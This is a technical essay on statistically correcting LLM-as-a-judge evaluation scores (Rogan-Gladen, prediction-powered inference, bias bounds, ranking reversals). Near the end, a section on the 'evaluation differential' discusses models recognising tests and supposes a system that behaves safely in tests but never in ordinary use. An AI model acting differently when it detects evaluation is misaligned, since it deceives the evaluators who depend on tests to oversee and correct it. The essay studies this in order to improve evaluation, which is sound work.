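The simplest 95% interval can be far too narrow when there are few labels. If a judge correctly fails all ten unacceptable replies in a calibration set, its estimated specificity is 1 and the formula gives that estimate zero variance. To avoid this, Lee, Zeng and colleagues, in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add one success and one failure to the counts used to estimate each of q1 and q0, and about two of each to the count used for the pass rate, before calculating the interval. They also shift the interval's centre slightly.

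In the example, the corrected interval runs from about 0.49 to 0.65, whereas the usual interval around the raw pass rate runs from 0.57 to 0.63. The extra width is necessary. In simulations with 1,000 judged items and 200 labels, the raw interval almost never contained the true value, except at the few values of θ where the judge's errors nearly cancelled out. The corrected interval contained it about 95% of the time at every value of θ tested. On Chatbot Arena, the corrected interval contained the true win rates of six models in 95–99% of trials, but it was between 18 and 27 percentage points wide, too wide to separate most competing models.

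No interval can make a correction reliable when it is based on almost no labels of one kind. The estimate is negative whenever p̂ is below 1 − q̂0, the estimated share of unacceptable answers that the judge passes. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), the specificity for one film catalogue was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected rates were negative. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a batch of customer transactions in which a judge flagged no defects, although human reviewers confirmed 23. When the observed rate is zero, the corrected rate is zero or negative for any judge with a positive J, so the evaluator can learn nothing about the true rate without more human review.

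Lee and colleagues also work out how to divide a fixed number of labels between acceptable and unacceptable replies. If the judge is accurate, the interval is shortest when

m0 ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[(1 − q0)/(1 − q1)] · m1.

They estimate the error rates in this formula from a pilot of about ten acceptable and ten unacceptable replies. If the judge in the example passed 80% of replies, the true rate would be 0.857, and the formula would assign 52 of 200 labels to unacceptable replies and 148 to acceptable ones. This split reduces the labels' contribution to the standard error to 0.032, from 0.038 with 100 labels of each kind.

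However, a simple random sample of 200 replies, about 29 of them unacceptable, would do just as well. The evaluator also can't tell which replies are unacceptable until someone has labelled them. Finding 52 unacceptable replies by random sampling would take about 364 labels, so quotas mainly make sense when the evaluator is choosing from replies that people have already labelled.

### Prediction-powered inference

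Prediction-powered inference, which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, corrects the average score without estimating sensitivity or specificity. The estimate is

θ̂ = (judge's average on the n unlabelled items) + (average of human label minus judge score on the m labelled items).

The first average has expected value p, and the second has expected value θ − p, so the sum has expected value θ. This is true for any judge, including one that gives grades, provided that the labelled items are a random sample from the same population and the labels are right on average. The variance is

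V = s²(judge)/n + s²(difference)/m.

In the example, the judge mislabels about 14% of replies and the differences have a variance of 0.142. This gives V = 0.24/1,000 + 0.142/200 = 0.00095, or a standard error of 0.031, which is smaller than the standard error from the labels alone. With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the labels do, which makes the corrected estimate less precise than one from the labels alone.

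A refinement called PPI++ prevents this by adjusting how much weight the judge gets. Let Ȳ be the average human label and p̂(cal) the judge's average on the same labelled items. The estimate becomes

θ̂ = Ȳ + λ·[p̂ − p̂(cal)].

If the judge scores the labelled replies higher than the rest, the labelled sample probably happened to contain unusually good replies, so the estimate moves down. On average the bracket is zero, so any fixed weight λ leaves the estimate unbiased. Its variance is

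V(λ) = s²(human)/m + λ²·s²(judge)·(1/n + 1/m) − 2λ·cov/m,

where cov is the covariance between the judge's scores and the human labels. Setting the derivative to zero gives the best weight and the variance it achieves:

λ* = [n/(n + m)] · cov/s²(judge),

V(λ*) = [s²(human)/m] · [1 − ρ²·n/(n + m)],

where ρ is the correlation between judge and human. A worthless judge has ρ = 0 and gets no weight, so the estimate falls back on the human labels.

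Setting λ = 1 gives the original version. Fiedler shows that λ = 1/J gives exactly the Rogan-Gladen estimate, so the methods differ only in the weight they put on the judge. The table compares them for 1,000 unlabelled and 200 labelled replies with a true rate of 0.571. The weaker judge has q1 = 0.5 and q0 = 0.8.

| Method | Weight, J = 0.7 | Standard error | Weight, J = 0.3 | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
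| Human labels alone | 0 | 0.035 | 0 | 0.035 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 1.43 | 0.041 | 3.33 | 0.120 |
| Prediction-powered | 1 | 0.031 | 1 | 0.043 |
| Tuned | 0.60 | 0.027 | 0.26 | 0.034 |

The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the weaker judge more weight, when it should get less.

Chen and colleagues prove that the original prediction-powered estimate has a smaller large-sample variance than Rogan-Gladen for every imperfect judge with a positive J. They also prove that, for pass/fail scores, the tuned version has the smallest large-sample variance of any standard estimator that makes no further assumptions. In their simulations, the tuned version's intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than the original's. When the judge's sensitivity and specificity were both 0.6, the Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as the tuned ones.

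They also tested the methods on 414 to 494 Chatbot Arena votes for each of three pairs of models, treating a random 10% as labelled. The judges were GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. The 90% intervals had an average width of 0.76 to 0.96 with Rogan-Gladen, 0.35 to 0.44 with the original prediction-powered method and 0.27 to 0.30 with the tuned version. Even the tuned version's intervals are wider than the roughly 0.25 that the about 45 labelled votes would give without any judge, so these judges were apparently too weak to add anything useful.

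For graded scores, a single weight isn't always enough. If human ratings rise steeply at the top of the judge's scale and hardly at all at the bottom, no straight line fits. Chen and colleagues use the labelled items to estimate the average human rating at each judge score, and replace the scores with these averages before correcting. In their simulations, this method gave narrower intervals than PPI++ when the relationship was curved.

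*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) uses a related estimator to plan how many human and judge ratings a study needs. It recommends collecting more human ratings on the kinds of items where the judge predicts them poorly. The evaluator must then weight the labels according to how likely each item was to be selected. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) points out that most methods of this kind assume the evaluator chooses items without looking at earlier results. An evaluator who keeps requesting votes on whichever models look closest needs a method that allows for choices based on those results.

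### The factor-two ceiling

If the judge can score unlimited items, the tuned variance falls to s²(human)/m × (1 − ρ²), so m human labels with a judge give the same variance as m/(1 − ρ²) human labels without one. That is twice as many labels when ρ² = 0.5 and ten times as many when ρ² = 0.9.

Dorner and colleagues show that this is essentially the best any unbiased method can do. Their main theorem shows that ρ² can't exceed one half if the judge is no more accurate than the model it is evaluating. Such a judge can therefore reduce the number of labels needed by at most half, no matter how many items it scores.

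For example, suppose a system gets 90% of questions right and the judge mislabels 10% of its answers. The most useful judge with this error rate would fail every wrong answer and an equal number of right ones, so even in this best case half of the answers it fails are right. Its ρ² is 0.44, so 100 labels give the same precision as 180 would without the judge. Any other split of the errors between right and wrong answers gives a lower correlation.

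In experiments on MMLU and MT-Bench, savings of more than a factor of two were rare, and occurred only when the strongest models judged much weaker ones. Gains were also weak on Lyu and Thompson's occupational ratings. The theorem doesn't apply if the judge marks more accurately than the system answers, which may be possible if the judge has a reference solution or can run the system's code. But it does apply when a new model may be better than every available judge, which is when evaluators most want help.

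Lee and colleagues work out when the Rogan-Gladen correction, with unlimited judge scores, has a smaller variance than the average of the same number of human labels. If the judge's sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction has the smaller variance only when the true rate is within √[1/2 − 1/(4J²)] of one half. No true rate satisfies this if J is below about 0.71. With J = 0.8, the true rate must be between 0.17 and 0.83.

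None of the seven judges tested on Chatbot Arena had an estimated sensitivity and specificity in the region where the correction beats human labels, though stronger judges such as Claude Opus 4.6 were closer to it. On AlpacaEval, a test of how well models follow instructions, even the small model GPT-4.1 mini was in that region, so whether the correction beats human labels depends on the task as well as the judge.

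This region turns out to be closely related to the factor-two ceiling. With unlimited judge scores and randomly chosen labels, the large-sample variance of the Rogan-Gladen estimate can be rewritten as

V = [s²(human)/m] · (1/ρ² − 1).

This variance is smaller than that of the human labels only if ρ² is greater than one half. Dorner and colleagues' theorem therefore implies that Rogan-Gladen can't improve on human labels when the judge is no more accurate than the system. The example judge's ρ² is exactly one half, so even with unlimited scores, the correction would only match the 200 labels, while tuned prediction-powered inference would halve their variance. An evaluator whose judge falls outside Lee and colleagues' region should try the tuned method before giving up on the judge.

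### When calibration does not transfer

So far, the labelled answers have come from the system under evaluation. Evaluators would often prefer to label one system's answers and reuse the calibration for the next, and the Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage here.

Suppose the labelled answers come from an earlier system with a true rate of θ(cal), and the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both systems. An estimate with weight λ then has a bias of

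(1 − λJ) · [θ(cal) − θ].

The bias is zero when λ = 1/J, but a smaller weight pulls the estimate toward the old system's true rate. If J is 0.7 and that rate was 20 points lower than the new system's, the original prediction-powered estimate is 6 points too low. The tuned estimate is about 12 points too low, because the weight that minimizes variance relies more heavily on the old labels. Lee and colleagues prefer Rogan-Gladen for this reason. It was the only one of five estimators that remained unbiased in their simulation of such a shift.

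This advantage disappears if the judge's error rates also change. Let Δq1 and Δq0 be the judge's actual sensitivity and specificity on the new system, minus the values that the evaluator assumed. Fiedler derives the resulting bias of the Rogan-Gladen estimate:

bias = [θ·Δq1 − (1 − θ)·Δq0] / J,

where J is the value from the old calibration. If the true rate is 0.571 and the specificity is really 0.75 instead of 0.80, the estimate is too high by 0.429 × 0.05/J. This is about 0.03 if J is 0.7 and 0.07 if J is 0.3. Labelling more of the old system's answers would make the estimate more precise without moving it any closer to the truth.

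*Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) explains how such a change can occur even if the judge treats every system the same way. Suppose a judge passes 95% of successful attempts that take few steps but only 65% of those that take many. If one-sixth of the successful attempts in the calibration set were long, the judge's sensitivity there is 0.90. For a new agent whose successes are half long and half short, it is 0.80. With the same true rate as before and J = 0.7, the corrected rate would be about 8 points too low. The paper shows that this bias depends on how judge accuracy varies with the features that differ between the systems, so a judge that was equally inaccurate on long and short attempts would not cause it.

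One remedy is to estimate q1 and q0 separately for short and long attempts, correct each group, and then average the results, weighting each group by its share of the new agent's attempts. Lee and colleagues suggest this for features such as length and style. It requires enough labels in every group, and the evaluator has to know which features matter.

Published evaluations sometimes have to assume that a judge's error rates on the calibration set also hold for the data being corrected. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used a judge to find pairs of similar comments in human and AI reviews of scientific papers. It applied a Rogan-Gladen correction to 65,704 pairs, with a sensitivity of 61/70 and a specificity of 91/94. The calibration set contained no pairs in which both comments came from people, and the paper acknowledges that the judge's error rates for those pairs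 are an untested assumption.

*Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) had 48 calibration rows for each of the two conditions it compared, and its corrected interval for the difference included zero. It points out that more calibration rows would narrow the interval but wouldn't show that the scorer makes the same errors on those rows as on the items the paper was meant to report on.

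### Comparisons that point the wrong way

Sharing calibration is especially risky when comparing two systems. Specificity cancels from the numerator, so the estimated gap is the gap in pass rates divided by J. If the judge treats the two systems differently, dividing by J also magnifies the part of the gap caused by that difference.

Fiedler simulated two models whose true accuracies differed by 5 points. When J was 0.3 for one model and 0.6 for the other, the shared correction was more biased than the raw scores, and its intervals contained the true gap less often. Tuned prediction-powered inference with separate labels for each model remained stable.

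Fiedler then compared two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The judges saw each model's reasoning without its final answer and decided whether it led to the correct one. The benchmark's answer key supplied the truth. Fiedler used one-third of the questions for calibration and tested the estimates on the rest. These are the results with Mistral Large as the judge, with 95% intervals in brackets:

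| Estimate of Gemma's lead over Qwen | Mathematics | Biology |
|---|---|---|
| Answer key | +0.003 | +0.048 |
| Raw judge scores | −0.046 (−0.078 to −0.016) | −0.127 (−0.173 to −0.079) |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −0.089 (−0.156 to −0.030) | −0.330 (−0.493 to −0.194) |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.037 (−0.176 to +0.081) | −0.002 (−0.635 to +0.528) |
| Tuned prediction-powered, separate labels | −0.007 (−0.050 to +0.034) | +0.142 (+0.090 to +0.195) |

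In biology, Gemma was almost 5 points better, but the raw scores put it 13 points behind and the shared correction put it 33 points behind. Both intervals exclude zero. Mistral Large marked 99% of Qwen's correct answers as correct but only 75% of Gemma's, so its J was 0.38 for Qwen and 0.09 for Gemma. The second judge, Gemma 4 31B, also favoured Qwen, even though it belongs to the same family as Gemma 3.

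The mathematics result is more worrying in one respect, because a reasonable check would not have prevented the error. J was 0.40 for Gemma and 0.52 for Qwen, but the interval for the difference included zero, so an evaluator could easily have concluded that sharing the calibration was safe. The judge's sensitivity and specificity were each 6 points lower for Gemma than for Qwen. According to Fiedler's formula, these differences account for about 5 points of the 7-point error in Gemma's score, and chance accounts for the rest.

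The tuned method was the most reliable, but its interval missed the true lead in biology. The method has no systematic bias when the labels are separate and randomly chosen, and with such a weak judge its estimate depends almost entirely on those labels. The calibration questions may have suited Gemma by chance. The second judge led to nearly the same wrong estimate, but it used the same split of the questions, so this isn't independent evidence of a deeper problem.

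Raw scores can also give the right lead by accident. On law questions, Mistral Large had a J below 0.2 for both models and greatly overestimated both accuracies. The two overestimates almost cancelled, so the raw lead of +0.025 was very close to the true lead of +0.026.

Fiedler recommends reporting q1, q0 and J for each system, along with the difference in J and its interval. If the difference is clearly not zero, the evaluator shouldn't use one calibration for both systems. But checking this requires labels for both systems, which reduces the number of labels that sharing a calibration saves.

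### Choosing among corrected judges

If an evaluator plans to correct the score, the judge with the smallest raw variance or bias may not be the best choice. Suppose managers accurately label 100 randomly chosen replies from the complaints assistant, and the judge scores another 400. The candidates are judges A and B, and judge C from the discussion of agreement rates, which wrongly passes 8% of replies and makes no other errors. The score estimated from the human labels alone has a variance of 0.0025.

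| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw variance | 0.0002 | 0.0006 | 0.0006 |
| Raw total error | 0.0066 | 0.0010 | 0.0070 |
| Variance after Rogan-Gladen | – | 0.0055 | 0.0018 |
| Variance after prediction-powered inference | 0.0018 | 0.0025 | 0.0014 |
| Variance after tuning | 0.0018 | 0.0017 | 0.0010 |

C is the best judge to correct, even though A has the lowest raw variance, B has the lowest raw total error, and C has the highest raw total error. The correction removes a judge's average error, so the remaining difference between judges depends on how well their scores track the human labels from one reply to the next. The squared correlations with those labels are 0.37 for A, 0.39 for B and 0.73 for C. After tuning, A and B are almost interchangeable, despite their very different raw total errors.

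The choice of correction also matters, because Rogan-Gladen makes B's total error about five times as large as it is with no correction. Fiedler cites a 2003 analysis by Greiner that found the same risk in disease testing. B's raw scores do as well here as C's corrected ones, but only because B's errors nearly cancel on this assistant, and 100 labels aren't enough to establish that they do.

The evaluator should therefore choose the judge and the correction together, to minimize the sum of the squared bias left after correction and the total variance, including variance from the labels. If the labels are accurate and cover a random sample of the current system's answers, the remaining bias is close to zero and the choice depends mainly on variance. If the labels come from another system, the choice still depends on bias as well.

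For example, suppose the 100 labels came from the earlier assistant, whose true rate was 0.65, and that C's sensitivity and specificity haven't changed. The original prediction-powered estimate then has a bias of 0.026 and a total error of about 0.0018. Rogan-Gladen has no bias but a total error of about 0.0023, so the prediction-powered estimate is still slightly better. With ten times as many labels and judged replies, the total error is about 0.0008 for the prediction-powered estimate and 0.0002 for Rogan-Gladen, which is now clearly better.

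If C's specificity were also 5 points lower on the current assistant, Rogan-Gladen would have a bias of about 0.03 at any sample size. The evaluator can't detect such a change from the old labels, so they have to decide how large a change is plausible. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* builds limits of this kind on a judge's error rates into the estimate.

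## Choosing when the bias cannot be measured

An evaluator may have no labels they trust, for example because the answers are too difficult for people to mark reliably or because the only labels come from a very different system. They can still choose a configuration by total error if they assume a range for each configuration's bias instead of estimating it.

### The worst-case rule

If a configuration's bias lies between −B and +B, its total error is at most B² + V. The worst-case rule, which statisticians call minimax, is to pick the configuration with the lowest value of this maximum.

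Suppose configurations C and D each score 100 replies (this C is unrelated to the earlier judge C). C has a variance of 0.0025 and D has a variance of 0.0004, but the evaluator assumes that C's bias is within ±0.02 and D's is within ±0.06. Adding the largest squared bias to the variance gives a largest possible total error of 0.0004 + 0.0025 = 0.0029 for C and 0.0036 + 0.0004 = 0.0040 for D. The evaluator would therefore choose C under the worst-case rule, but D if they compared only variances.

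Other ranges can reverse the choice:

| Range for C | Range for D | Worst case for C | Worst case for D | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.02 | ±0.06 | 0.0029 | 0.0040 | C |
| ±0.02 | ±0.04 | 0.0029 | 0.0020 | D |
| ±0.04 | ±0.06 | 0.0041 | 0.0040 | D |
| ±0.06 | ±0.06 | 0.0061 | 0.0040 | D |
| ±0.02 | 0 to +0.06 | 0.0029 | 0.0013 | D |

When the two ranges are equal, the rule always picks the configuration with the smaller variance. So an evaluator with no reason to think one judge is less biased than another chooses by variance alone. In the last row, the evaluator knows that D is lenient. Subtracting 0.03 from D's score leaves a bias within ±0.03, which makes D a much better choice than the alternative.

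The choice also depends on the sample size. C and D have the same worst case at about 66 replies, and D's is smaller with fewer.

A range for a judge's error rates is often easier to defend than a range for its bias. Suppose the evaluator believes the judge's sensitivity is between 0.80 and 0.90, its specificity is between 0.75 and 0.85, and the true pass rate is between 0.4 and 0.6. The bias could then be anywhere from −0.06 to +0.11. *Minimizing Sensitivity to Model Misspecification* (2018) applies the same idea to statistical models in general. The analyst assumes a limit on how far the truth may lie from the model, works out the largest bias this could cause, and picks the estimator with the smallest worst-case mean squared error.

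One objection to the worst-case rule is that a configuration's actual bias may be smaller than the rule assumes. If every bias within the original ranges were equally likely, the expected total error would be about 0.0026 for C and 0.0016 for D, so D would be the better choice. The worst-case rule makes more sense for an evaluator who can't justify assigning probabilities to the biases, or who has to guarantee a limit on the error.

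Even then, the choice depends on what the evaluator guarantees. Extending a 95% interval by B on each side guarantees at least 95% coverage for every bias in the range. This gives ±0.118 for C and ±0.099 for D, so D has the shorter guaranteed interval despite its larger worst-case total error.

### Combining a judge with a few labels

An evaluator with a few accurate labels doesn't have to choose between them and the judge. Suppose the average of 100 human labels has a variance of 0.0025, and D scores a separate sample of replies. A weighted average with weight w on the labels has a worst-case total error of

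w² × 0.0025 + (1 − w)² × 0.0040.

This is smallest at w = 0.62, where it is 0.0015, compared with 0.0025 for the labels alone and 0.0040 for D alone.

In *Adapting to Misspecification*, Armstrong, Kline and Sun (2023) study this problem in economics, where researchers often have one precise estimate that relies on a doubtful assumption and another that is noisier but unbiased. They warn that the error can grow without limit if the assumed range for the bias is too narrow. In the example, the combination is worse than the labels alone once D's bias exceeds about 0.10. At a bias of 0.30, the combination's total error is 0.014, nearly six times that of the labels.

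For analysts who can't defend a range for the bias, Armstrong and colleagues propose an adaptive estimate. If the unbiased estimate and the precise one differ by less than a certain number of standard errors, the analyst uses the precise estimate. Otherwise, the analyst moves the unbiased estimate toward the precise one by that number of standard errors.

One of their examples is the effect of an additional newspaper on voter turnout. The precise estimate was 0.26 percentage points (standard error 0.09), and the unbiased one was 0.43 (standard error 0.14). The difference of 0.17 had a standard error of about 0.107. The best threshold for this pair of standard errors is 0.64, so the adaptive estimate is 0.43 − 0.64 × 0.107 = 0.36.

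At this threshold, the mean squared error is never more than 46% above what an analyst who knew the size of the bias could achieve. The usual practice of switching to the unbiased estimate only when the difference is statistically significant can produce an error 118% above that level. When the bias is large, the adaptive method is less accurate than the unbiased estimate alone. It also needs at least one unbiased estimate, so an evaluator with no trustworthy labels can't use it.

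### Minimizing variance under a cap on bias

A buyer or regulator might require the bias to stay below a fixed limit. The evaluator could then discard every configuration whose assumed range of bias exceeds the limit, and choose the one with the smallest variance from the rest.

Wiens (2025), in *Minimum Variance Designs With Constrained Maximum Bias*, analyzes this rule for the kind of experiment that Box and Draper studied. A minimax design minimizes the weighted sum

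(1 − ν) × variance + ν × worst-case squared bias,

where the weight ν is larger if the truth may lie further from the model, relative to the noise. Wiens proves that each minimax design also has the smallest variance of any design whose worst-case bias is no larger than its own. The proof is short. If another design had a smaller variance without exceeding that bias, its weighted sum would also be smaller, which contradicts the fact that the minimax design minimizes the sum. The same argument works with variance and bias exchanged, so a minimax design also minimizes the worst-case bias under a cap on variance.

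His straight-line example has 40 possible measurement points. Spreading the measurements evenly gives a variance of 80 and a worst-case squared bias of 1, in relative units. Putting half of them at each end lowers the variance to 54 but raises the worst-case squared bias to 20. Capping the bias gives a compromise between these extremes.

To help experimenters choose a compromise, Wiens suggests looking at the coefficient of maximum bias, which is the largest possible bias divided by the standard error. It is 0.4 for configuration C and 3 for configuration D. In the worst case, C's ordinary 95% interval would contain the true value about 93% of the time, but D's only about 15%.

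The equivalence is weaker when an evaluator has only a few judges to choose from. Suppose a third candidate, E, has a bias within ±0.045 and a variance of 0.0018. An evaluator who caps bias at 0.05 rejects D and prefers E to C because E has the smaller variance. But E's worst-case total error is 0.0038, compared with 0.0029 for C, and no value of ν would make E's weighted sum the smallest of the three. A cap is therefore a good rule if the limit on bias is a real requirement, but a poor substitute for comparing total errors.

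### Limits on a judge's error rates

*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* develops a method that builds limits on the judge's error rates into its estimate of how often a system fails. Here θ is the share of answers that fail, q1 is the share of failures that the judge flags, and 1 − q0 is the share of sound answers that it flags (its false alarm rate).

Such limits give a range for θ even without any labels. Suppose a judge flags 12.5% of answers, and the evaluator believes the judge's sensitivity is between 0.7 and 0.9 and its false alarm rate is between 3% and 7%. Applying the Rogan-Gladen correction at the extremes gives a failure rate between 6.6% and 14.2%. Judging more answers would reduce the sampling error in the 12.5% but would not remove this uncertainty.

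With a few labels, the paper uses constrained maximum likelihood. The inputs are m answers with both human and judge labels, n answers with judge labels only, and an interval for each of the judge's error rates. A labelled answer falls into one of four groups:

- a failure that the judge flags, with probability θ·q1;
- a failure that it misses, with probability θ(1 − q1);
- a sound answer that it flags, with probability (1 − θ)(1 − q0);
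- a sound answer that it passes, with probability (1 − θ)q0.

The judge flags an unlabelled answer with probability p = θ·q1 + (1 − θ)(1 − q0). The estimates are the values of θ, q1 and q0 that make the observed counts most probable while keeping q1 and q0 inside their intervals.

The intervals help, for example, when the judge flags a larger share of the unlabelled answers than the labelled ones would suggest. Either the system fails more often than it did in the labelled sample, or the judge raises more false alarms. Without limits on the judge's error rates, the method attributes part of the discrepancy to each. With tight limits, it attributes most of the discrepancy to the failure rate θ. This makes the estimate more precise if the limits are right, but wrong limits bias it.

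The paper calculates each interval by starting with every error rate equally plausible, updating on the labels, and keeping the central 75% of the resulting distribution. If the judge flags 17 of 20 labelled failures, the interval for its sensitivity is about 0.72 to 0.91. If it flags 170 of 200, the interval is about 0.82 to 0.88. If each interval contains the true rate three-quarters of the time, at least one of an evaluation's two intervals is wrong about 44% of the time.

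**When the limits are wrong.** The paper's theory covers the simpler case where the evaluator fixes each error rate at a single value. If both values are correct, the large-sample variance is

V = [θ(1 − θ)/m] / (1 + ρ²·n/m),

where ρ is the correlation between judge and human labels. With no limits at all, the variance is the same as for tuned prediction-powered inference.

Suppose the true failure rate is 10%, the judge's sensitivity is 80% and its false alarm rate is 5%. With 100 labelled answers and 1,000 unlabelled ones, the standard error of the estimated failure rate is 0.030 using the labels alone. Adding the judge's verdicts lowers it to 0.023 if the judge's error rates are estimated without limits, and to 0.013 if they are fixed at their correct values.

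If the fixed values are wrong, the estimate has a bias of approximately

−[nJV/(p(1 − p))] × [θ·δ1 + (1 − θ)·δ0],

where δ1 and δ0 are the errors in the assumed sensitivity and false alarm rate. When failures are rare, the false alarm rate matters far more. In the example, getting it wrong by about 1.9 percentage points adds as much squared bias as fixing the values saves in variance. The sensitivity could be wrong by about 17 points before doing the same damage, though the formula is only rough for errors that large.

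The tolerable error in the assumed values shrinks as the sample grows. If the assumed false alarm rate is wrong by one percentage point, fixing the values lowers the total error for samples of up to about 370 labelled and 3,700 unlabelled answers. With larger samples, the evaluator would do better without limits on the values.

The paper tested the interval version on two public datasets. The tasks were to estimate how often a small language model misclassified toxic comments in Jigsaw, a collection of online comments, and how often Alpaca-7B gave unsafe answers in SafeRLHF. The mean squared error was up to about 9% lower than with tuned prediction-powered inference, which is roughly the benefit of having 10% more labels. The gains were largest when labels were scarce.

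A second version sorts the answers into three groups by the judge's confidence and makes a separate estimate for each group. It reduced the error by up to about 23% on Jigsaw and 30% on SafeRLHF. Accounting for a judge being less reliable on some answers than others may therefore help more than limiting its average error rates.

These experiments treat the datasets' human labels as correct, so they don't show how the method performs with untrustworthy labels. The practical method also uses the same labels to set the intervals and to estimate θ, an important feature that the theory leaves out.

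### Publishing the results of many configurations

If evaluators can't justify choosing a single configuration, they can report how much the conclusion changes across all the reasonable ones. *SafetyRepro* (Li, Fan and Zhuang, 2026) did this for three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks. The benchmarks cover truthfulness (TruthfulQA), social bias (BBQ and CrowS-Pairs), implicit hate speech (ToxiGen) and needless refusals (XSTest).

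They varied the prompt template, the randomness of the output, the number of worked examples in the prompt and the scoring method. One scoring method extracted an answer from the model's free text, and the other took the listed answer to which the model gave the highest probability. Neither used a language model as a judge. This gave 48 configurations for most benchmarks and 12 for CrowS-Pairs, which only allows the second scoring method. The full grid had 612 cells, one for each combination of model, benchmark and configuration.

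For each pair of models, Li and colleagues counted the configurations in which the first scored higher, N₊, and those in which the second did, N₋. Their reversal measure is

min(N₊, N₋) / total number of configurations.

It is zero if no two configurations put the models in opposite orders, and its maximum is one half. The table shows the largest value among the three pairs on each benchmark. The last column leaves out two less standard settings: high randomness and a prompt that asks for step-by-step reasoning.

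| Benchmark | All configurations | Free text only | Answer probabilities only | Standard settings only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | 47.9% | 36.1% | 0% | 40.7% |
| BBQ | 43.8% | 25.0% | 8.3% | 40.7% |
| ToxiGen | 35.4% | 36.1% | 41.7% | 44.4% |
| XSTest | 29.2% | 36.1% | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| CrowS-Pairs | 25.0% | – | 25.0% | 0% |

On XSTest, an evaluator could produce any of the six rankings of the three models by choosing the configuration. With only the standard settings, five of the six were still possible.

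Some of these reversals come from measuring different things. A model may assign the highest probability to the correct answer on a list but write a different answer when asked to respond freely. On TruthfulQA, all 12 configurations that used answer probabilities ranked the models identically, so an evaluator who wanted to measure how well models pick from a list would have a stable ranking. Deciding first which ability to measure can therefore remove some of the disagreement. But reversals remained on four benchmarks when Li and colleagues considered only free-text scoring.

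Standard evaluation packages also hide differences of this kind. When Li and colleagues ran nominally the same test of Qwen in three popular packages, its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages scored different forms of the answers, so these gaps don't isolate the effect of any one setting.

The reversal measure counts a lead of one question the same as a lead of 50, so noise could produce a high value for two nearly equal models. The study also covers only three small models, compressed to run on consumer hardware, and one fixed set of about 300 questions per benchmark. Larger models with clearly different abilities might swap ranks less often.

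Publishing the range makes it harder to report only the most favourable configuration, particularly if the evaluator fixes the list before seeing results, as Li and colleagues did. But whoever writes the list can still influence the range, and the true value may lie outside it. For the complaints assistant, configurations A and B would give a range of 0.50 to 0.56, which excludes the true pass rate of 0.48.

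### Different systems with identical scores

Suppose 48% of the assistant's replies are acceptable during tests, but only 40% are acceptable with real customers. If the evaluator wants to estimate the rate with real customers, A's bias is 0.16 instead of 0.08, and B's is 0.10 instead of 0.02. Accurate human labels on the test replies would also give a rate that is 0.08 too high, so the evaluator couldn't use them to detect or correct this part of the bias.

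*The Evaluation Differential* (Vishwarupe, Shadbolt and colleagues, 2026) uses its title phrase for this gap between a system's behaviour in test-like conditions and in ordinary use. It cites Anthropic research that found internal signs of a model recognizing a test in about 26% of problems from the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified, but in under 1% of real conversations. This doesn't show how much the model's behaviour changed, but it makes a change plausible.

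They prove that an average score can't reveal the gap between how often a system behaves safely in test-like situations and how often it does in ordinary use. Suppose an evaluator draws half of the conditions from each but reports only the overall average. One system behaves safely in every test-like situation and never in ordinary use. Another behaves safely half the time in both. Both systems score 0.5, but the gap is 1 for the first and 0 for the second. With more runs, the evaluator could estimate the 0.5 more precisely but still couldn't tell the systems apart.

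The evaluator therefore has to report the two conditions separately, using the same tasks and a scoring method that treats both alike. Otherwise, a change in the judge could look like a change in the system. If a task has no counterpart in ordinary use, this comparison is impossible, and Vishwarupe and colleagues would classify a claim about deployment as undetermined.

Santos-Grueiro (2026) gives a more general result in *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment*. If a system can respond to signs that someone is testing it, a finite set of behavioural tests can only narrow the possibilities to a class of systems that behave identically in those tests. The tests can still find failures, but passing them doesn't show which system in that class the evaluator has.

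One additional test is sometimes enough to separate two candidates. In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) study tests that change a system's input and check whether its output changes accordingly. In their example, a model estimates the speed of a falling droplet from a video that also shows a ruler. The answer should depend on how far the droplet moves across the image, the ruler's scale, and the frame rate given in the prompt.

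If an evaluator relabels the ruler so that each mark represents twice the distance, the estimated speed should double. If it doesn't change, the model may be ignoring the ruler, or it may be giving the same answer to every video. Relabelling the ruler by a factor of ten doesn't help, but enlarging the whole image does:

| System | Ruler relabelled ×2 | Ruler relabelled ×10 | Image enlarged ×2 | Frame rate ×2 |
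|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all three inputs | ×2 | ×10 | no change | ×2 |
| Ignores only the ruler | no change | no change | ×2 | ×2 |
| Ignores only the frame rate | ×2 | ×10 | no change | no change |
| Always gives the same answer | no change | no change | no change | no change |

Doubling the size of the image doubles both the distance the droplet appears to move and the spacing of the ruler's marks, so a model will double its estimate if it ignores the ruler but not if it reads the marks.

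Khanbayov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds for all systems whose output is a constant times a power of each input. An exponent of zero means that the input does not affect the output. Multiplying the inputs by known factors changes the logarithm of the output by a weighted sum of the exponents, so each test gives one linear equation. Finding k exponents requires k independent equations. Enlarging an existing test only multiplies both sides of its equation by a constant, so the smallest useful change is to add a test that varies the inputs in a different combination.

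The researchers also calculated the score that a model could get without looking at the video. When they asked models to read the ruler's scale, they used the true, halved and doubled scales equally often, so a model that always gave the same answer could be right at most one-third of the time. Three vision-language models did worse, with one correct answer in 726 in total, because they nearly always gave round numbers that matched none of the scales. When the researchers told the same models to ignore the video and always report the true scale, each scored exactly one-third.

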